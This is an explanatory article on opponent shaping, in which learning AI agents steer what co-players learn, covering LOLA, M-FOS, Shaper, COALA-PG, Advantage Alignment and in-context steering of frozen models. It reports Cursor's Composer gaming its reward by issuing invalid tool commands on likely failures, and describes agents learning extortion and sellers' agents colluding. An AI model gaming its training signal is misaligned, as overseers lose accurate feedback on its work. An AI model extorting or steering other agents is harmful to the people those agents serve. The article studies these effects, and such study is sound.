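# Risks and benefits of AI agents that shape one another's learning after deployment

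## Agents that keep learning after they are deployed

An AI agent is a program that chooses an action, observes what follows and chooses again. It might edit code, negotiate a purchase or set the price of a flight. Developers usually finish training an agent before they release it, but some agents keep learning while people use them. When several learning agents interact, each learns partly from what the others do. An agent can therefore choose actions to change how the others will behave later. Researchers call this "opponent shaping", or just shaping. The other agents in an interaction may well be partners, so "co-player" is a better word for them than "opponent".

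In laboratory games, shaping has led selfish agents to cooperate, but it has also let one agent exploit another. Even cooperation can do harm when the agents are sellers, because buyers may face higher prices. How much this matters outside the laboratory depends first on which agents learn after release and how they do so.

### Three forms of learning after release

The best-known agents run on large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks consist of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts learning after release into three forms, according to what changes.

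In-context learning lasts only for the current session. The model reads the session's history and responds differently because of it, so an agent whose first two offers were refused can take both refusals into account when making a third. Stored memory lasts longer because the system writes notes to a file or database outside the model and reads them back in later sessions, while the model's weights stay the same. A weight update changes the model itself, and the change persists even when the model has no record of the experience in its context.

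Given an input x, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is its internal state, made up of the session so far, the stored notes and the weights. Each exchange can change z through the input the system receives, the output it gives and the feedback it gets. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers, regardless of who asks it or when.

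*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

### Which systems learn from live use

The weights of the big language models mostly stay fixed between releases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not change a model's weights or configuration after release, and that any updated version gets a new name. The software around the model can change, which sometimes shifts its behaviour slightly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job changes none of its weights. The company may collect such feedback and train a later version on it. Weights stay fixed partly because new training tends to overwrite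 what a network has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

By contrast, companies now widely sell products with memory. ChatGPT has had a form of it since April 2024, at first as a list of facts that users mostly had to ask it to save. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 replacement, a background process that goes through a user's past conversations and keeps an updated summary for future ones. Anthropic offers developers a similar feature for agents, still in research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, a "dream" takes an existing memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions and produces a new store, with duplicates merged, stale entries replaced and new patterns added. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that developers can review each change before it takes effect or let the process update memory automatically,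 and that the process can pool lessons across agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that several agents can share one store, and that a log shows which agent and session each memory came from, so that a developer can roll a store back.

How much these agents learn is less clear. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested whether AI systems improve through a sequence of experiences in six domains, and found that accumulated memory often hurt performance. The agents generalised wrongly from what they had stored or relied on outdated notes. The test covered in-context learning and stored memory but not weight updates. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, optimists about current training methods argue that if a model could hold six months of work experience in its context, nobody would need to update the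 weights from deployment. They may be right, but the memory systems in the test were far from having that ability.

At least one company updates the weights of its commercial models from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains two models on the responses of the programmers who use them. The first, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say this approach is unusual and that most other providers train on static datasets or paid labellers' work. The second model, Composer, is a coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours, each trained on billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions.

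It is debatable whether Cursor's Composer counts as an agent that learns continuously. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their main definition and describe weight changes after deployment as a research topic. Cursor's engineers also test each new version before releasing it. Still, a model that changes several times a day in response to its users is much closer to a continuous learner than to a model that stays fixed for months. We would need separate evidence to know whether pricing software, advertising bidders and trading programs learn from live use.

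### Policy, reward and gradient

Cursor's Tab model is a convenient place to see how this sort of learning works. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For Tab the situation is the state of the programmer's code, and the actions are the suggestions it could show, including none. A reward is a number that scores each action afterwards. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of theirs: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

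0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25%. So a policy that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is better than one in four, and otherwise keeps quiet.

A policy-gradient step moves the model towards such a policy by trial and error. The model acts with some randomness, the system records the reward for each action, and the training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. The method needs actions from the current policy, so after every step Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more data. For Tab, each release and round of data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor,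 and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The method reinforces whatever the reward favours, including behaviour that nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

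### Why two naive learners end in mutual defection

Composer's broken commands came from a flaw in the reward. Two learners can end up with a bad outcome even when each one's reward is exactly what its owner wants. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first and the co-player's second.

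| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the co-player does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the co-player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the co-player defects. The same is true for the co-player, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse than if all had cooperated. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

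In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q, the agent's average payoff is 2q − p and the co-player's is 2p − q. Suppose both are naive learners, which improve their own reward by trial and error and treat the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. The agent can change only p, and its payoff falls by as much as p rises, whatever q is. Its gradient therefore always points towards defection, and so does the co-player's.

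Suppose both learners start by cooperating half the time, which earns each of them 0.5 a round, and each learning step changes a learner's probability of cooperating by 0.1. After one step, both cooperate 40% of the time and earn 0.4. After five steps, neither cooperates and both earn 0. Each learner's own step raises its payoff by 0.1, as expected from the gradient, but the co-player's simultaneous step lowers it by 0.2.

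Repetition should encourage cooperation, because in the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet round after round and each can base its next move on the last round. The strategy tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability a after the agent has cooperated, and with probability b after the agent has defected. If the agent cooperates at a steady rate p over a long game, its average payoff changes with p at the rate 2(a − b) − 1. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff if a − b is more than one half, that is, if the co-player's behaviour depends strongly enough on how the agent treats it. Against tit-for-tat, a − b is 1, so the gradient points towards cooperation.

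Two untrained learners don't usually start there. Their early moves are close to random, so a − b is near zero and defection earns more reward. A learner could in principle change this by becoming more responsive, so that its co-player would learn that cooperation earns more. But a naive learner treats the co-player's policy as fixed, so its gradient doesn't account for anything the co-player might later learn.

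Experiments support this. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, trained pairs of naive learners on the iterated game, with every payoff 2 lower than in the table above. Both learners finished at −2.0 per round, the score for mutual defection, with no measurable variation between runs. In a richer version, the agents moved around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and only about a tenth of the coins that naive pairs collected were cooperate coins. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model, Google's Gemma 2, to play each other over games of 20 rounds. Each copy was trained to maximise its own payoff, and the two also ended in mutual defection.

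### How one agent's behaviour becomes another's training data

Khan and colleagues write the naive learner's update in a form that shows where the influence comes in. With θ₁ for the agent's weights and θ₂ for the co-player's, the co-player's new weights after an episode of play are

θ₂ + α ∇J₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where α is the size of the step, J₂ is the co-player's expected reward, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the co-player's own weights. The agent's weights θ₁ appear inside J₂, because the co-player's reward depends on what both of them do. So the agent can alter the co-player's next update just by playing differently. It needs no access to the co-player's code, weights or training system.

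A naive learner drifts towards defection against an unresponsive co-player but can drift towards cooperation against tit-for-tat, as in the earlier calculation. Its algorithm and goal are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the co-player's behaviour. A shaping agent chooses its actions taking into account how they affect what other agents learn, and researchers have developed several algorithms for training one.

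Stored memory gives co-players a similar way to influence what an agent learns, though this is an inference from how the products work. If a memory system builds its notes from past transcripts, a co-player in those sessions wrote some of the source material. If several agents share a memory store, a lesson one agent learned from a single co-player could reach the others.

Laboratory experiments may overstate how much one agent can shape another's learning. In the games of Khan and colleagues and of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaping agent is the learner's only co-player, so it affects all of the learner's training data. By contrast, each Composer user provides only a tiny share of the responses used to train a new version, and those users are human programmers, not learning agents. Influence should be strongest where a learner repeatedly meets the same few co-players, as a seller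 does in a market with two or three rivals.

Khan and colleagues, who developed the shaping method Shaper, wrote in the ethics statement at the end of their paper, "Shaping can be used for good and bad." They expected learning agents to reach the real world, for example as self-driving cars that learn on the road, and wanted to know whether shaping would still produce cooperation in harder environments. They thought immediate harm to society unlikely because the research was at an early stage and had few practical uses. Since then, Cursor has started retraining a commercial agent on live responses several times a day. Garcia Segura and colleagues have also shown that a language-model agent can steer another's weight updates through play alone, towards coordination in some games and exploitation in others.

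## How one agent steers another agent's learning

A naive learner's gradient leaves out the effect of the learner's behaviour on what the co-player learns. The most direct way to build a shaping agent is to add that effect to the gradient, as *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) did with an algorithm called LOLA. Most later methods aim for the same result with less information about the co-player, or account for effects further into the future.

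### Adding the co-player's next step to the gradient

Let V₁ be the agent's average reward and V₂ the co-player's (the J₂ of the earlier formula). Both depend on the agent's weights θ₁ and the co-player's weights θ₂. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is again the naive co-player's next update, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to the agent's weights and the co-player's weights. The agent therefore scores its policy against the co-player as it will be after that update.

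If the step is small, the quantity splits approximately into two parts:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The second part multiplies the co-player's movement by what that movement is worth to the agent. Foerster and colleagues then take the gradient with respect to θ₁. They let Δθ₂ vary with θ₁ but hold ∇₂V₁ fixed, and they leave the effect of that simplification to future work. The agent's update then points in the direction

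∇₁V₁ + α (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁.

The first term is the naive gradient and the second is the shaping term. The second derivatives in the matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ describe how a change in the agent's weights would change the co-player's gradient. Multiplying the matrix by ∇₂V₁ gives the effect of that change on the agent's reward.

A game with one number per player makes this concrete. Suppose the co-player cooperates at rate y, and the agent answers cooperation with cooperation at rate x, so that x is its willingness to reward. As in the earlier table, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The average payoffs are

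V₁ = 2y − xy and V₂ = 2xy − y.

Let x and y both start at 0.5, and let the co-player's step size α be 0.5. The agent's naive gradient is −y, or −0.5, because with y fixed, rewarding the co-player only lowers the agent's own payoff. A naive agent therefore rewards the co-player less and less until it stops.

The agent needs two more derivatives to calculate the shaping term. Its own payoff rises with y at the rate 2 − x, which is 1.5. The co-player's gradient, 2x − 1, rises by 2 for each unit of x. The shaping term is therefore 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = +1.5. The total is +1.0, so the LOLA agent rewards more.

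Taking an actual step confirms the sign. At x = 0.5 the co-player's gradient is zero, so y stays at 0.5 and the agent earns 0.75. If the agent raises x to 0.6, its payoff drops at once to 0.70. But the co-player's gradient is now 0.2, its next step takes y to 0.6, and the agent then earns 0.84. If the agent lowers x to 0.4 instead, it earns 0.80 for the moment, the co-player steps down to y = 0.4, and the agent's payoff falls to 0.64. (The simplification does no harm here, because the part it drops is zero when the co-player's gradient is zero. That won't hold in general.)

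### Where a one-step forecast goes wrong

The exact version of LOLA uses the co-player's weights, reward function and step size, and assumes that the co-player only follows its own gradient. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates the derivatives from sampled play but still needs the co-player's weights. Another version replaces those weights with a model of the co-player fitted to its recent moves.

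LOLA works less well when an agent has to fit a model of the other agent from its moves than when it has access to the other agent's weights. Foerster and colleagues compared the two in the Coin Game, in which two agents, each with its own colour, collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 points when the other agent picks up a coin of the first agent's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's weights picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, against about 60% for agents with fitted models. Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent can't recover the true weights by watching moves. The fitted model also doesn't include the other agent's rewards or step size.

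In the worked example, the LOLA agent keeps rewarding only if the step size α is above 1/6. If α is 0.1, the shaping term shrinks to 0.3, the total becomes −0.2, and the agent stops rewarding, as the naive agent does. But a slow learner can be worth shaping. If the agent holds x at 0.6, y rises by 0.02 with each update. The agent's payoff passes 0.75 after the second update, and by the fifth episode its total is higher than if it had stayed at x = 0.5. LOLA doesn't account for this because its calculation covers only one update ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, call such methods myopic for this reason.

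Simulating more updates can make the results worse. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents with an improved version of LOLA that looked up to 20 updates ahead. Looking a few updates ahead worked well, but with many, the simulated naive co-player became very different from the real one. Each agent learned to exploit a naive learner, which its real co-player was not, and both earned low rewards.

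Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each is built to assume that the other is a naive learner. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 100 points if neither swerves. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA agents tended to drive straight on, which teaches a naive learner to swerve, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 points.

Foerster and colleagues tried a "second-order" agent that expects its co-player to use LOLA. It needs third derivatives, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma it scored −1.17 a round against a LOLA agent, slightly worse than the −1.04 an ordinary LOLA agent scored. The co-player could also be second-order, in which case the agent would need to be third-order.

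### Treating a whole episode as one move

Lu and colleagues avoided the formula for the co-player's update by changing what counts as a move. Their method, M-FOS, places a "meta-game" on top of the ordinary game. One step of the meta-game is a whole episode of play. The agent's move is to choose a policy for that episode, its reward is everything it earns during the episode, and the co-player learns between episodes. Training repeats the following loop:

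1. The agent and the co-player start with fresh policies.
2. They play one episode.
3. The co-player updates its policy with its own learning algorithm.
4. The agent's meta-policy takes in what it can observe and sets the agent's policy for the next episode.
5. After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total reward over all the episodes.

The loop needs neither the co-player's parameters nor the derivative of its update, because the co-player's learning is part of the environment. Cursor can likewise train its Tab model without a formula for how programmers decide. If generous play in early episodes makes the co-player more cooperative in later ones, the agent's total reward goes up, and training reinforces the generous play. In the slow-learner example, an agent trained this way could discover that x = 0.6 increases its total reward,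 because its score covers every episode and not just the next one.

In its simplest experiments, on two-action games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS's meta-policy received both players' policies directly. Each policy consisted of five probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the Coin Game, the meta-policy received only past play, which it turned into a list of numbers that guided a second network's moves. The Coin Game is therefore the better test of whether M-FOS works from behaviour alone.

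The larger difficulty is that the agent has to practice against many fresh co-players. In the two-action games, Lu and colleagues trained over runs of 100 episodes with a batch size of 4,096, and every run began with a fresh co-player. That's easy in a simulator, but a seller can't restart a rival's pricing software thousands of times, so it would have to train its agent against a stand-in that learns in much the same way. Although the agent no longer needs the co-player's weights, its developer still needs a fair idea of how the co-player learns.

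When two M-FOS agents train together, neither uses a formula for how the other learns, so they avoid the endless regress of each modeling the other's model of it. But each is an independent learner in the meta-game, and the outcome again depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents.

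### One memory for moves and for learning

M-FOS uses one network to choose policies and another to choose moves. Khan and colleagues found that a single network was enough. Their method, Shaper, uses a recurrent network, whose internal memory changes with every move. Shaper keeps this memory between episodes and resets it only at the end of a "trial" of many episodes. Shaper's weights stay fixed during a trial, while the co-player updates after every episode.

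Within an episode, the agent's memory stores the moves so far, which Khan and colleagues call history. The agent needs this history to reward or punish its co-player. Across episodes, the memory also stores information about how the co-player has changed, which they call context.

To test whether memory of earlier episodes matters, Khan and colleagues stopped the co-player's learning after two episodes. Shaping has no effect on a co-player that no longer learns, so their agent, Shaper, should switch to exploiting the co-player's final policy. Shaper did switch, and averaged −0.8 a round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1. A version whose memory they wiped between episodes averaged −1.25.

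Context is not always necessary, though. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. With two-round episodes, Shaper earned 0.5 a round and the wiped version earned nothing. With 100-round episodes, both earned 0.5 a round, because a long episode reveals enough about the co-player's current policy.

Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies. This method adds random noise to the network's weights, plays out whole trials with each variant and moves the weights towards the variants with the highest total rewards. It worked better than policy gradients in long games. In a grid-based prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned 15.5 points an episode when trained with evolution strategies and 7.4 with policy gradients.

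Khan and colleagues also showed that a high score against a learner is weak evidence of shaping. In the Coin Game, a skilled agent could take every coin before a newly started co-player reached any, which left the co-player with nothing to learn from. An agent with no memory also did about as well as Shaper in that game, because the positions of the players and coins often reveal who has just defected. These findings weaken the original Coin Game evidence for M-FOS. The study's other grid games provide better evidence, and M-FOS did shape its co-players in them, though less well than Shaper.

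### Counting the co-player's training batches

Evolution strategies score each trial only by its total reward. A policy gradient can credit individual actions, so it ought to learn faster. Meulemans and colleagues found that earlier policy gradient methods had done badly at shaping partly because they assigned credit incorrectly when the co-player learned from batches.

In practice, a learning agent usually collects data from many games, averages what it learns from them and makes a single update. Foerster and colleagues gave the example of a company that pools data from its fleet of self-driving cars, trains a new policy on it and sends that policy to every car. Cursor follows the same pattern when it retrains its coding models.

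Suppose the agent and co-player play B games in parallel, and the co-player then makes one update based on all of them. An action in one game affects only that game until the update, and then affects every game because the updated co-player plays in all of them. But that game is only one of the B games behind the update, so the action influences the update about 1/B as much as it would if the co-player had learned from that game alone.

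Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, builds this into the policy gradient. For each action a that the agent takes in game b, the estimator adds up

∇ log π(a | h) × (1/B) × (N_b + L₁ + L₂ + … + L_B)

over all actions in all B games. Here π(a | h) is the probability of the action given the long history h, which runs across episodes. N_b is the reward still to come in game b during the current episode, and L₁ to L_B are the rewards in each of the B games during all later episodes. The factor ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the rest is the action's score.

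Suppose B is 16 and a generous move loses the agent 1 point now. Suppose also that making this move in all 16 games would teach the co-player enough to gain the agent 3 more points in each later game. A generous move in one game has a sixteenth of that effect, so it adds 3/16 of a point to each of 16 games, or 3 points in total. The move's score is (−1 + 3)/16, or +1/8. Because the score is positive, training makes the move more likely.

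The rule in M-FOS divides the later rewards by 16 but counts the current reward in full. The same move therefore scores −1 + 3/16, or −13/16, and training discourages it even though the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. Treating each game as separate gives the same wrong answer, because the move gets credit for only one game's share of the later gain. All three calculations agree when the batch has one game, and the error grows with the size of the batch. Lu and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how the M-FOS rule handles batches, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from the published code.

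COALA-PG also sums over the games in a batch, whereas a standard policy gradient averages over them. One generous move in each of the 16 games contributes 16 × 1/8 = 2 to the gradient. Without the sum, this signal would shrink as batches grew.

Shaping is a net loss for an agent that plays in only one of the co-player's 16 games while strangers play in the rest. The agent gives up a full point and gets back 3/16, so −13/16 is the correct net payoff in its case. A single Composer user is in a similar position. An agent in this position can still gain from shaping if it can wait long enough for small effects to add up.

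Meulemans and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right gradient on average. Single estimates are very noisy, so in practice they add a learned forecast of future reward to reduce the noise. The method doesn't require second derivatives or access to the co-player's weights or learning rule. However, the formula depends on when the co-player updates and which games it learns from. The training procedure also has to distinguish naive co-players from other shaping agents, because it uses the ordinary policy gradient against other shaping agents. The agent itself isn't told which kind it is facing and has to infer this from play.

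The main drawback is again the amount of practice required. Even for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a very simple game, each training step used 128 co-players, each playing 16 parallel games through 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Over 3,000 steps, that comes to about 1.2 billion rounds.

LOLA is close to a special case of COALA-PG. If the agent remembers only the current episode, and the naive co-players in training start from the real co-player's current weights, COALA-PG estimates the gradient of nearly the same quantity as LOLA. LOLA calculates the co-player's response from a model, whereas COALA-PG measures it from play. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model gives LOLA more detailed information. That detail can be harmful if the model is inaccurate.

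### Making the co-player's helpful moves pay

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a shortcut that needs neither imagined updates nor long runs of episodes. It uses the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. A player's advantage at round t is the return it can expect after the moves made in that round, minus the return it could expect on average from the same situation. A positive advantage means the round went better than usual for that player.

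An ordinary policy gradient makes each of the agent's actions more or less likely according to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ S(t) A₂(t), where S(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t.

A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rounds count for less, and β sets the strength of the extra term. S(t) adds up the agent's own past advantages. When the shared history has been good for the agent, S(t) is positive and the agent favours actions that are good for the co-player. When the history has been bad, S(t) is negative and the agent favours actions that hurt the co-player.

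Suppose βγ = 0.5 and an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the co-player. After a good history, with S(t) = +2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and the agent learns to take the action. After a bad history, with S(t) = −2, it is −1.5, and the agent learns to avoid the action. If the advantages are instead +0.5 for the agent and −1 for the co-player, the modified advantage is −0.5 after the good history and +1.5 after the bad one, so the agent learns the opposite.

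The formula follows from two assumptions: each player learns to maximise its own return, and the co-player chooses an action b with probability proportional to exp(βQ₂(b)), where Q₂(b) is the return it expects from b. More profitable actions are therefore more likely. Part of Q₂(b) depends on how the agent will respond. If the co-player did something at round k that helped the agent, so that A₁(k) is positive, the agent can act in the co-player's favour at a later round t. This raises the return to the earlier action and makes the co-player more likely to repeat it. Each such pair of rounds contributes a product A₁(k)A₂(t), and these products sum to the extra term. The derivation ignores the factor that makes the co-player's probabilities add up to 1.

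This idea is closely related to LOLA. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term also consists of products of the two players' advantages, although their proof relies on a restrictive assumption about how the weights encode the policy.

The agent mainly needs to estimate A₂, which requires the co-player's rewards. In Duque and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm had access to these rewards. In one experiment, two players negotiated over items they valued differently. Players normally know only their own valuations, but Duque and colleagues made both sets public so that their method would not have an unfair edge over the ordinary learner it competed with. A seller in a real market would have to guess its rival's profits, and if the guess had the wrong sign, the seller would punish its rival when it meant to reward it.

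Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because every action the players still use there has an advantage of zero. They present this as a guarantee of stability. The result also holds at bad equilibria, so the term would not move two agents away from mutual defection once they had settled into it completely. The method has to take effect earlier, while the players still try both actions.

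The choice of β can change which behavior agents learn. In one experiment, seven agents harvested apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. With β = 0.5, most training runs led to greedy harvesting. With β = 1, agents guarded their own bushes and drove others off. With β = 2, most runs led to restrained harvesting, which had the best collective result, but greedy agents could exploit the restrained ones. Training in the negotiation game was unstable, and Duque and colleagues had to pick the best version from each run instead of the final one.

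With more than two players, the formula sums the advantages of all the co-players. The agent can respond to whether the group has treated it well, but the extra term doesn't identify which co-player was responsible. In a market with several sellers, that would make it hard to punish only the seller that cut its price.

### Steering a model whose weights never change

The methods described so far work on a co-player that updates its weights, which large language models mostly don't do between releases. But fixed weights fix only the rule that turns a history into an action. The model's actions can still change with the history, and the other agent writes part of that history. If training has produced a rule that amounts to working out what the other agent is doing and giving the best reply, the model behaves like a naive learner within a single session, because reading each new round changes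 its behavior as a weight update would.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested this with small models in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They first trained a model against many fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities. The model wasn't told which strategy it was facing, but it learned to identify the strategy from the first moves and settle on the best reply within the episode.

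They then froze this model and trained a second one against it. The second model learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. The frozen model ended up cooperating on unfair terms, although its weights had not changed. It was vulnerable because it adapted well to the second model's current strategy but didn't account for the chance that holding out might lead the second model to offer better terms.

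The second model did learn through weight updates, by a method that Weis and colleagues call predictive policy improvement. A network p learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses p to simulate how the game might continue after each action a and to estimate the return Q(a). It then chooses a with probability proportional to p(a) × exp(βQ(a)), where β sets how strongly it favours high returns. Weis and colleagues retrain the network on the resulting games and repeat the process. All of the frozen model's adaptation happens inside one episode, so an agent that maximises its reward over the episode will take that adaptation into account, even though nothing in the procedure refers to the frozen model's weights or treats that model as a learner.

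This removes the biggest practical obstacle to M-FOS and its successors, the need to restart the co-player thousands of times. A model with fixed weights and no stored memory restarts with every new session. Anyone who can open sessions with a commercial agent could practise against the agent itself, and what they learned would keep working until the next release. This is an inference from how the products work, as Weis and colleagues tested only small networks in one game. They expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, which also adapt in context and train on varied data. It may work less reliably there, because a language model's instructions and training habits also affect its replies, so it won't always give the most profitable one.

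Steering of this kind ends with the session, unless the system stores notes that carry it into later ones.

### What each method requires

| Method | Information about the co-player | Time horizon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its weights or a model fitted to its moves, its rewards and its step size | One update, or a few in later versions | Second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from play |
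| M-FOS | A learning co-player to practise on, plus its current policy (two-action games) or past play (Coin Game) | 100 episodes in two-action games, 16 in the Coin Game | Thousands of fresh starts |
| Shaper | A learning co-player to practise on, and past play | A whole trial of many episodes | Full trials for every variant of the weights |
| COALA-PG | A learning co-player to practise on, when it updates and which games it learns from | 20 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma, up to 100 in a harder game | About 1.2 billion rounds in the prisoner's dilemma |
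| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, or a good estimate of them | One episode, with distant rounds counting for less | 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor for small games, 24 hours for the harvesting game |
| Steering in context | Repeated sessions with the same frozen model | One session, 100 rounds in the experiment | Reinforcement learning over many sessions |

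## When steering leads to cooperation

A shaping agent maximises its own reward, just as a naive learner does. It can still learn to cooperate, because it gets more reward from a co-player that has learned to cooperate than from one that has learned to defect. Whether this happens depends heavily on which co-players the agent trains with. The most detailed evidence comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma in a form simple enough to calculate every gradient exactly. Each player received a reward of 1 per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, as in the earlier table.

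### How two extorters come to cooperate

Each player's policy again consisted of five probabilities of cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues first trained shaping agents only against naive learners. The shaping agents learned extortion, even when they started out always defecting.

The researchers then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative. To see why, suppose a simplified extorter cooperates 75% of the time after its co-player cooperates, and never after its co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates earns 0.5 a round, while the extorter earns 1.25. This is unfair to the co-player, but it would earn nothing by defecting.

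If two such extorters meet, each cooperates only when the other has just done so. Cooperation soon stops and both earn 0. But if one begins to forgive 10% of defections, it earns about 0.10 a round and the other about 0.24. The forgiving agent has gained, so its learning algorithm reinforces the change. The other agent has the same incentive, and once both forgive 10% of defections, each earns about 0.29. Each agent's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more, so ordinary learning moves both away from extortion.

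### Why the naive learners matter

Meulemans and colleagues next trained agents in groups. Shaping agents learned to cooperate with one another when their group also included naive learners, but they never escaped mutual defection when the group contained only shaping agents.

The difference comes from what an agent can learn by experimenting. An agent that always defects can gain against a naive learner by sometimes cooperating just after the learner has cooperated, because this teaches the learner to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues checked the gradient for such an agent in a mixed group. Of the five probabilities, the gradient increased only the probability of cooperating after the learner has cooperated. Mutual defection is therefore not a Nash equilibrium in a mixed group.

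The same experiment gains an agent nothing when its co-player is another shaping agent that always defects. The co-player never cooperates, so the agent has nothing to reward. The co-player's policy also stays the same throughout the series of games, so the agent never sees its own behaviour change what the co-player learns.

When agents in a mixed group started from almost constant defection, they quickly learned to shape the naive learners. They began cooperating with each other later, and fairly suddenly. An agent has a reason to cooperate on the first move against another shaping agent, but not against a naive learner. The final policies weren't quite tit-for-tat, because small departures from it shape naive learners faster, but the agents still cooperated fully with each other.

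The shaping agents cooperated with one another but continued to extort the naive learners, so a mixed group can benefit the shaping agents while treating the naive learners unfairly.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained with COALA-PG. Three quarters of each agent's training co-players were naive learners, and the rest were other shaping agents. The shaping agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the shaping agents no longer cooperated.

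Training in a mixed group wasn't enough to produce cooperation. With the same network but the M-FOS learning rule, the whole group ended up defecting. M-FOS gives too much weight to current rewards when co-players learn from batches. M-FOS agents cooperated when the shaping agents they trained with used COALA-PG. Each kind then averaged about 0.85 per round, where mutual cooperation earns 1.

### Why LOLA should not look too far ahead

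LOLA agents can learn to cooperate with each other without any naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the co-player that LOLA simulates. The simulated co-player updates like a naive learner, which gives the agent a reason to extort it. But the simulation starts from the real co-player's current weights, and the real co-player is also learning to extort. After one or two simulated updates, the simulated co-player still plays much like an extorter, so the agent also has a reason to cooperate.

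LOLA agents that looked 20 simulated updates ahead scored badly against each other because only the incentive to extort remained by then.

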